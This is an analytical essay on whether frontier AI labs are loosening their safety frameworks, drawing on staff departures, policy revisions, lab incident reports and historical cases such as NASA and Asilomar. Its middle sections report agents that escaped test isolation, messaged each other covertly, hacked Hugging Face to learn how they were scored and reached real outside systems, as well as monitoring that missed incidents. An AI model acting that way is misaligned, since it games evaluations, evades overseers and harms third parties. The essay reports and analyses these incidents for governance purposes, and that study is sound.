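These cases and the earlier ones don't by themselves show that OpenAI's safety staff have lost faith in the company, since people change jobs for many reasons. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* compares leading safety there to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* cautions that it would be unfair to assume a shared disagreement without evidence.

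People who leave a lab aren't a random sample of its staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 100 safety employees and 20 of them think it is reckless. If 40% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80 leave in a year, eight people will leave from each group. Half of those leaving will call the lab reckless, though four-fifths of the staff disagree. Newspapers will mostly quote the eight critics, because people who leave contentedly for a better job don't write essays about it.

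The bias can also run the other way. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that the company had never enforced it and that it would fix the paperwork. While the clause existed, outsiders could infer very little from a former employee's silence. The *AI Safety Index* reviewers accuse Meta of actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so silence from its former employees may still be uninformative.

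Departures are therefore poor evidence of how many people are worried, but somewhat better evidence about particular practices. Five people confirmed Leike's account of the computing shortage. Robinson's complaint about pace deserves weight because of the job he held, but it would deserve more if he or a colleague could name a launch where testers asked for extra time and OpenAI refused. The best evidence of how many people worry comes from those who stayed, including the lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

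### Do safety teams change decisions?

The AI pioneers who met at Lake Como in 1972 named research that might help but did none of it. Today's frontier labs employ people to do such research, publish policies that outsiders can grade, and let evaluators examine at least some of their records. Even a lab that neglects safety by its own standards may do more about it than the whole field did in 1972.

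Some decisions suggest that safety work has influence. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some work in 2026, but the pauses followed break-ins that publicly embarrassed the industry, so it is hard to tell how much the safety teams contributed. In the clearest case of a safety team asking for something that leaders didn't want to give, the leaders refused Superalignment's requests for chips.

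The public record probably makes safety teams look weaker than they are, because outsiders are less likely to hear about their successes than their failures. If a safety researcher privately persuades a manager to hold a model back for two weeks, people outside the company are unlikely to find out. A researcher who fails may resign and write an essay about it.

OpenAI could clear up some of the doubt by publishing how often its leaders have overridden the Safety Advisory Group. If they never have, the group might be very influential, or it might avoid recommending anything they would dislike. Outsiders would also need to see the group's recommendations to tell which is true.

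## Are labs relaxing their own limits as warning signs accumulate?

A lab can follow its safety staff's advice every time and still become less careful if it keeps loosening the rules they apply. NASA loosened its limits for the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters this way, with an analysis to justify each step. Frontier labs have rewritten their safety frameworks many times since 2023, and many of the changes were probably sensible, since nobody had written such policies before. A revision looks like learning if the lab makes it well before the old limit would have stopped anything, on evidence that would have justified the change anyway, but it looks more like drift if the lab was about to hit the limit.

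### What the labs changed

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

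| Change | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI would not release a model that it still rated "high" for persuasion after adding safeguards | The framework no longer covers persuasion |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No provision for relaxing safeguards because of a rival | OpenAI may relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The framework covered dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research | It also covers harmful manipulation, and says more about models that might resist human control |
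| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic publishes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and makes some commitments depend on competitors |

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. It had rated several models "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked a release. The limit hadn't blocked any releases yet, which counts against calling the change drift, though a later model might well have reached it. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar danger to its own framework, citing its research on how AI can change people's beliefs. It is hard to see what new evidence could have justified both decisions.

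Critics of Google DeepMind have focused more on whether the company keeps its promises than on the wording of its framework. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on the model, and 60 British politicians accused it of breaking a commitment.

A smaller change had the most suspicious timing. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with lasting access to the systems that hold a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had held to that standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained that the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. Perhaps no company can stop a determined insider, and a standard nobody can meet isn't much use, but Anthropic could have worked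 that out before the standard was about to apply.

All three labs have written that some of their precautions depend on what rivals do. OpenAI promised to announce any relaxation publicly, and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some precautions would protect society only if other developers adopted them too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". These clauses roughly amount to matching a rival, which was each lab's best strategy over a range of stakes in the two-lab race worked out earlier. It is reasonable for one lab to adopt them, but if every lab does, the least careful one can end up setting the standard for the rest.

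### Anthropic's 2026 revision

When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of use had taught it much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, saw this as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his complaints, including that the new version abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop by itself when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the change was necessary for flexibility.

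The reviewers who graded the labs for the Future of Life Institute also thought the industry was relaxing its limits. According to the news site Forkast, they wrote that industry leaders had weakened or dropped promises to pause near a dangerous threshold, and that these "moving goalposts" had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, was more sympathetic in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought a company did better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. But it noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and it worried that other labs would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

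GovAI makes a good defense, but in doing so it concedes much of what the critics say. If a company drops a promise because it wouldn't have kept it, the promise was about to constrain the company. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. So it didn't break its word in the narrow sense, but the earlier versions of the policy gave readers good reason to think that it would stop.

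There is some evidence that the old rule was becoming hard to satisfy. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. Anthropic was therefore struggling to make a convincing safety case at about the time it dropped its requirement to make one. The risk may still have been low, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

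Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since February. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so Anthropic can't cite the low risk as proof that the threshold hadn't been crossed.

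Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed the research threshold because it had learned to measure the danger better or because its models had reached it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. This is a fair concern in a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word, and METR was uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

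### What OpenAI knew before the July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Many of the agents looking for a way to cheat had impossible tasks, which the test's designers hadn't intended.

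OpenAI had some warning that its agents might misbehave. Forkast reports that METR ran a pilot exercise with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and concluded in May that agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to do so. OpenAI's models had also been involved in earlier incidents during training, which the company described at the Black Hat security conference in August. The people running the July test may have known very little about those incidents, since OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert them to the attack itself.

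The agents started coordinating on July 8 and began targeting Hugging Face on July 11. Many of their runs ended on July 12, for reasons the investigators didn't know, and their activity then wound down. OpenAI says five agents got into some of its own research computers on July 19. Either OpenAI hadn't yet discovered the first breach, or it hadn't fixed what made the second one possible.

OpenAI responded better than NASA did in 1985, when managers placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for every flight. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Greenblatt to investigate. They had planned to spend two days at its offices, but the company brought them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on August 18 it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems,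 and that it had delayed a model release for a safety review.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover, and excluded the earlier training incidents, the later breach, and its own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but not which managers had seen a warning or what they had decided about it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The commission that investigated *Challenger* didn't have to worry about being invited back, but these investigators admitted they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this had affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

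California's lawsuit may provide some of the missing evidence. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. To prove that, its lawyers will presumably want internal records showing what OpenAI expected. On the evidence so far, the break-in looks more like structural secrecy than normalization of deviance, because the people in charge seem to have missed the warnings rather than grown used to them. Records showing that managers knew about the training incidents and launched the test anyway would change that assessment.

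Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had reached the internet and hacked into companies from environments that were supposed to be secure. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

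### What a clean record can show

Both companies' models have been involved in real incidents, but none has caused a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give a reason not to treat this as evidence that the safeguards work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, they agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

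Their review was fairly light and relied on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't redact anything. Examples missing from the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for a clean record matters because models keep getting more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If it is misaligned and capable enough to do serious harm, it has a 50% chance of visibly doing so within a year. After a year with no such harm, the chance that it is misaligned falls to:

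(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.11

If the model is so limited that even a misaligned one would have only a 1% chance of doing visible harm, the same quiet year leaves the chance of misalignment almost unchanged, at 19.8%. A developer who takes that year as proof of good alignment and builds a more capable successor the same way has learned almost nothing about whether the successor is safe.

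Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as one of several reasons to think severe, hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones, but it acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Good test results can also mislead. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company has made its models safer or has simply trained them to do well on the tests.

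A record can also look clean because nobody has found the incidents. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

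Anthropic therefore didn't know about the January incident when it assessed its models in February and called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low". The incident doesn't prove that estimate wrong, because entering a system during a badly configured test is far less serious than causing a catastrophe. But the evidence behind the estimate looked better than it should have. The company was also quick to find a reassuring explanation. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, it attributed the incidents to "the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Amodei has since agreed that it could have handled the letter better.

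Anthropic has filters meant to block help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms. If none of them misused the models, that is evidence of how those people behaved, but it doesn't show that the filters work.

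### Getting used to trusting the machines

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argued that companies increasingly treat language models' output as reliable, although it is unpredictable and an attacker can manipulate it. A team lets an AI agent act without approval, nothing bad happens, and the team drops another check, without anyone having to decide that the model has become trustworthy. People come to mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

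Rehberger was writing mainly about attacks on AI products, but safety work now depends on AI output too. Anthropic's first search for incidents relied on AI agents and missed the January case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. METR's investigators wrote that they had to delegate much of their analysis of the Hugging Face attack to "often-unreliable AI agents" because there was so much data. Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

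Reading 481 million transcripts at a minute each would take one person about 4,000 working years, so relying on AI to read them isn't in itself a sign that labs are relaxing their limits. METR's investigators were also open about the weakness of their tools. Whether people keep testing these tools matters more. Anthropic's larger scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but a scan that missed 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24).

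### Evidence of growing caution

Some of what the labs did in 2026 is evidence against the idea that they are relaxing their limits. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Cotra reports that after the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety.

Amodei went further on November 30, when he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks very substantial when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter said Anthropic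 was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

Anthropic set a standard that it didn't yet meet and held back a valuable project until it could, which is close to the opposite of what NASA did with the O-rings. If Amodei's account is right, the company acted without waiting for an accident.

However, the delay may not postpone dangerous capabilities by much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of only two to three days, based on a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying a training run but continuing its research, so it can presumably start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

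Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. This is an experiment, but Lifland expects it to matter more than the training delay if the company continues it while AI takes over AI research. The wait would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. By the same method of estimation, that would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

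Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day waiting period almost too short to discuss. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Lifland views the waiting period more favorably, partly because it lets a lab practice slowing down. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, while Amodei seems to think the United States could do most of the work alone.

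A six-week delay can be too short to protect anyone and still be evidence that Anthropic isn't drifting, by showing that the company will give up something valuable for safety. But Anthropic's leaders chose the delay, and they can reverse that decision. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it. In January, outsiders may learn whether Anthropic resumes training because it has met its new standard or because the six weeks are up.

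## What has made researchers take danger seriously?

Long before Anthropic delayed its training run, physicists building the atomic bomb and biologists learning to splice genes took time to ask whether their work might cause a disaster. Both groups were close to a breakthrough they badly wanted, and the dangers they considered hadn't yet hurt anyone.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might burn up the atmosphere. The blast might be hot enough to fuse nuclei in the air, which would release more heat and might spread the reaction around the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division and was an authority on fusion. Bethe later recalled that physicists had ruled this out before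 the first test in July 1945, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in August 1946, though the wartime version may have differed slightly. A reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the heat escapes. Nitrogen was the most worrying because it is abundant and its nuclei release a lot of energy when they fuse. But hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it, and most of this radiation leaves the hot region because air is so transparent.

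Where the three physicists didn't know a number, they assumed a value that made ignition more likely. For example, nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that the nuclei react whenever they touch. Even with these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was smallest a little above 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains. Heating a large enough ball of air, about 57 meters in radius, to that temperature would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, even if no energy were wasted. The bomb tested in 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

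They didn't claim to be certain. They wrote that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, so more work was highly desirable. Teller had also told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because physicists were then extrapolating further from what they knew. (He was trying to reassure Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to stress the contrast.)

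Several things made this danger easy to take seriously. Teller could explain in a sentence how the disaster would happen, and his colleagues could check it with the kind of physics they were already using to design the bomb. He was one of them, so nobody could dismiss him as an outsider. The check took a few people's time and didn't delay the project. It also gave the answer everybody wanted, and we don't know what they would have done if it had shown energy gains slightly larger than losses. Rotblat recalled that most of his colleagues gave much less thought to how governments would use the bomb, a question no calculation could settle.

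### The biologists' pause

In 1972 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, told him this was dangerous. Berg was annoyed, but he asked colleagues about it and put the experiment on hold. The next year a new method made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms, and scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks.

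The Academy chose Berg to lead the inquiry. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Berg and his colleagues admitted in their letter that this would postpone or possibly end some worthwhile research. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that many scientists disliked the request but all of them complied.

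The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that lawyers and 16 journalists also took part. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict guidelines, with stronger precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health issued its own guidelines in July 1976 and made them a condition of funding.

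In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) examined why so many scientists cooperated. The organizers were leaders of the field, and three won Nobel Prizes. Scientists could describe particular accidents that might follow from experiments they already had the equipment to do, even though people called the risks speculative. The committee also kept its list of forbidden experiments short so that more scientists would accept it.

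The scientists also acted partly out of self-interest, since many expected the government to regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. On the last night, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt someone. By most accounts this frightened the audience, and they agreed on recommendations the next day.

The feared accidents never happened. Berg and Singer say that scientists have done millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon changed his mind, and Distillations quotes him calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". His description is a bit unfair, since even a small chance of an epidemic can justify a short pause.

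But because the danger was so small, we can't tell from this case whether the precautions would have worked. The biologists relied partly on a strain of *E. coli* that was supposed to be unable to survive outside the laboratory, but it later proved hardier than they thought. Grace also doubts that they would have given up the research without strong evidence of danger. Several participants noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe and worried about everybody else's. Pollack, who had raised the alarm, said he would probably have rationalized his concerns away if his own work had been at stake.

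Critics object to who made the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the scientists considered only the risks they knew best, chiefly accidental leaks from laboratories, and so kept control of their own research. They left out biological weapons, ethics and the deliberate release of modified organisms. Fights over genetically modified crops continued for decades afterward.

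Berg and Singer reply that the organizers left ethics out on purpose, because time was short and the applications were still remote. The narrow agenda probably made it easier to agree. It also meant that people who wanted to do the experiments chose which dangers to consider, while Stanford was trying to patent the technique. If the heads of frontier labs wrote rules for themselves, they would face the same objection, with far more money at stake.

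### Which of these conditions AI has

| What helped | Igniting the atmosphere | Recombinant DNA | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific way for the disaster to happen | Nitrogen fuses and heats the air around it | Bacteria carry a cancer gene into someone's gut | Partly. Agents have broken out of tests, but people dispute how this could lead to catastrophe |
| A check using the field's own methods | Compare the heat gained with the heat lost | Partly. Biologists could try to develop weakened bacteria, but had little data on the risk | Partly. Researchers can test current models but not their successors |
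| Respected insiders | Teller and Bethe | Berg and other leading biologists | Yes. Hinton, Bengio and over a thousand lab employees have spoken up |
| A pause that costs little | Nobody had to pause | About seven months for a short list of experiments | No. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart |

When Grace made a similar comparison in 2015, efforts to reduce AI risk looked much less promising. AI researchers rarely led them, and most concerned dangers at least fifteen years away. Both obstacles have mostly gone, since prominent AI researchers now lead the warnings and lab leaders expect AGI within a few years.

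Researchers would now give up more by pausing. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees suspected a voluntary agreement like the one at Asilomar would be harder to reach today, partly because competition and commercial pressure are stronger. Berg advised scientists to find common cause with the public before companies get involved, and it is too late for that in AI. But companies aren't always an obstacle. Biotechnology firms didn't have to obey the 1976 guidelines, but Grace found that they followed them more rigorously than most universities did, because they had strong incentives and more money for safety.

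### Putting an outsider in the laboratory

Few researchers will ever be asked to join a moratorium, so a more practical remedy for those who think risk is another team's job is to have someone regularly ask them about it as they work. Erik Fisher developed a method for this in which an ethicist or social scientist spends weeks in a laboratory. As researchers make decisions, the visitor asks what they are deciding, what they are taking into account, what else they could do, and what would happen if they did it.

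For *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) studied PhD students in molecular biology in the Netherlands and Arizona. He spent 12 weeks with four of them and, for comparison, interviewed another four only at the beginning and end. In one group, nobody seemed to wear a lab coat, although some members felt strongly about following the safety rules. After he gave a talk about issues like this, several people started wearing coats again. One had left a coat on a chair, expecting raised eyebrows, and put it on after seeing a colleague wearing one, because they would no longer be alone. AI researchers who keep quiet about their worries may likewise be waiting for a colleague to speak up.

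The deeper conversations changed what people thought about more than what they did. One student said that nobody would build a cell from scratch for perhaps twenty years, so he saw no need to ask whether anyone should. Schuurbiers pointed out that twenty years earlier, few people would have predicted that ordering a synthetic gene, as the student had just done, would become routine. The student then began to wonder about misuse and regulation, though there is no sign that he changed his experiments.

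A newer study, *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026), had similar results. It followed four early-career researchers for 12 weeks. At the start, one of them counted only project partners and companies as stakeholders, but at the end also included people in public spaces. A fifth participant dropped out after five weeks for lack of time.

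These studies are tiny, and the people running the exercises also judged the results. The newer one had no comparison group. *The implementation of embedded researchers in policy, public services, and commercial settings*, a review of a broader range of such placements, found it unclear what changes to expect or whether they would last. At frontier labs, the busiest teams would also be the most likely to drop out. The method seems worth trying because it is cheap, but a lab should measure whether anyone changes a test or delays a release, as well as whether people say they think differently.

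### Stories for engineers who don't see the point

Many companies ask engineers to fill in a form about possible harms. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) watched this fail at a technology organization. Its governance team wrote templates, ran training and coached people one by one, but one data scientist still skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its forms after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately said the project had none.

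The researchers suspected that engineers had heard the same few news stories about racist or sexist algorithms so often that they no longer saw a connection to their own work. So they used a language model to write "sticky stories", short accounts of surprising, severe and concrete harm from an engineer's own system. In one, software that schedules elevator repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible elevator. It keeps postponing repairs until the elevator breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

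They then tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI. Those who read sticky stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The effect is large, but the study was small and measured what people did during the exercise. The researchers say a lasting change of attitude could take years to observe.

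The stories address the belief, common among the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed, that a risk has nothing to do with one's own project. They don't show how likely a harm is, and because the system picks the most severe stories it can produce, a reader could end up fearing the wrong harm. A lab could use the method to get engineers to look for problems, then use tests to decide which are real.

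Wong points out that most ethics tools are designed for people who can change the product, which many engineers can't do. A form or a better story can help an engineer notice a danger, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to act on it. He therefore recommends also redesigning the organization's processes, including existing ones such as security and privacy reviews.

### Someone with the power to say no

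After the *Columbia* accident, the investigators recommended giving that authority to a separate group of engineers at NASA. This group would control the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would get its budget directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This addresses production pressure because the people trying to launch on time would no longer decide when to change a limit.

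NASA put a version of this into practice, with mixed results. In 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching *Discovery* because foam might still break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator overruled them. They didn't appeal, since the crew could have waited for rescue on the space station, and the flight landed safely. Unlike the managers who made the final decision to launch *Challenger*, the administrator had heard the objection directly from the people who held it.

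The shuttle flew 22 more times after *Columbia* without another loss. That is encouraging but weak evidence for the reforms. If the risk had stayed at its earlier rate, two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been:

(111/113)²² = 0.68

An equivalent body at a frontier lab would control the thresholds in the safety framework, and a product team would have to persuade it to change one. The chief executive could still overrule it, as at NASA, but would have to do so openly and on the record. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already has part of this role, though it is unclear how much power it has.

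### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both try to make these arrangements harder for a lab to ignore. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million:

- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons.
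- They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
- They must give safety staff a way to report serious dangers anonymously, and tell directors and officers about those reports at least every three months.

The law also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone in the company who can address it. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to being fired, the company has to prove that it would have fired them anyway, whereas at Thiokol the engineers had to prove that the shuttle wasn't ready. But this protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with one, METR, so it might not have helped him.

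The EU Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to say who is responsible for overseeing, managing and independently checking severe risks at every level of the company. They also promise to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which the Superalignment team said it lacked. The Code also describes a healthy risk culture, in which, for example, staff are free to challenge decisions about risk and bosses don't reward excessive risk-taking. A company can use anonymous surveys to check whether people feel able to raise concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused when it came out in 2025.

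Both sets of rules are now enforceable. California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties since January, and under the AI Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, less than a fortieth of what the average Anthropic employee could raise by selling shares. The EU's fines can be much larger, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion.

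It is too early to say whether either law has made a lab more careful. Labs may fill in the required documents as thoughtlessly as the data scientists in Nahar's study filled in theirs. Even labs that fill them in conscientiously and follow their own frameworks may miss the risk if those frameworks measure the wrong things. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks and that emerging safety practices often conflict with established risk management.

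### Making the lab pay

None of these rules makes a lab pay for most of the harm it does to others. Liability would, but only until the lab went bankrupt. In the two-lab race described earlier, that could happen before the loss was large enough to make being careful the better choice.

Compulsory insurance would help with some of this. A company that goes bankrupt after a disaster can't pay its victims, but an insurer can. The insurer would also charge riskier labs more before anything went wrong, and would have a reason to inspect them. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none yet from an AI system escaping human control. Private insurers similarly wouldn't cover the worst nuclear accidents, so in 1957 the US Congress capped what the industry could owe and left the public to bear much of the remaining risk. A similar cap for AI would remove much of the incentive for care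 where the possible harm is greatest.

California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face may show how far existing law reaches. California alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, which sounds more like a claim about responsibility for harm than a complaint about missing paperwork. If the suit succeeds, other labs will have a financial reason to find out what their agents might do, because they will have trouble defending themselves by saying they hadn't checked.

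There is little direct evidence that the threat of liability changes what researchers do, apart from Dworkin's talk at Asilomar. He explained existing law to people who had apparently not thought much about how it applied to them. Any frontier lab could invite a lawyer to do the same for its engineers.
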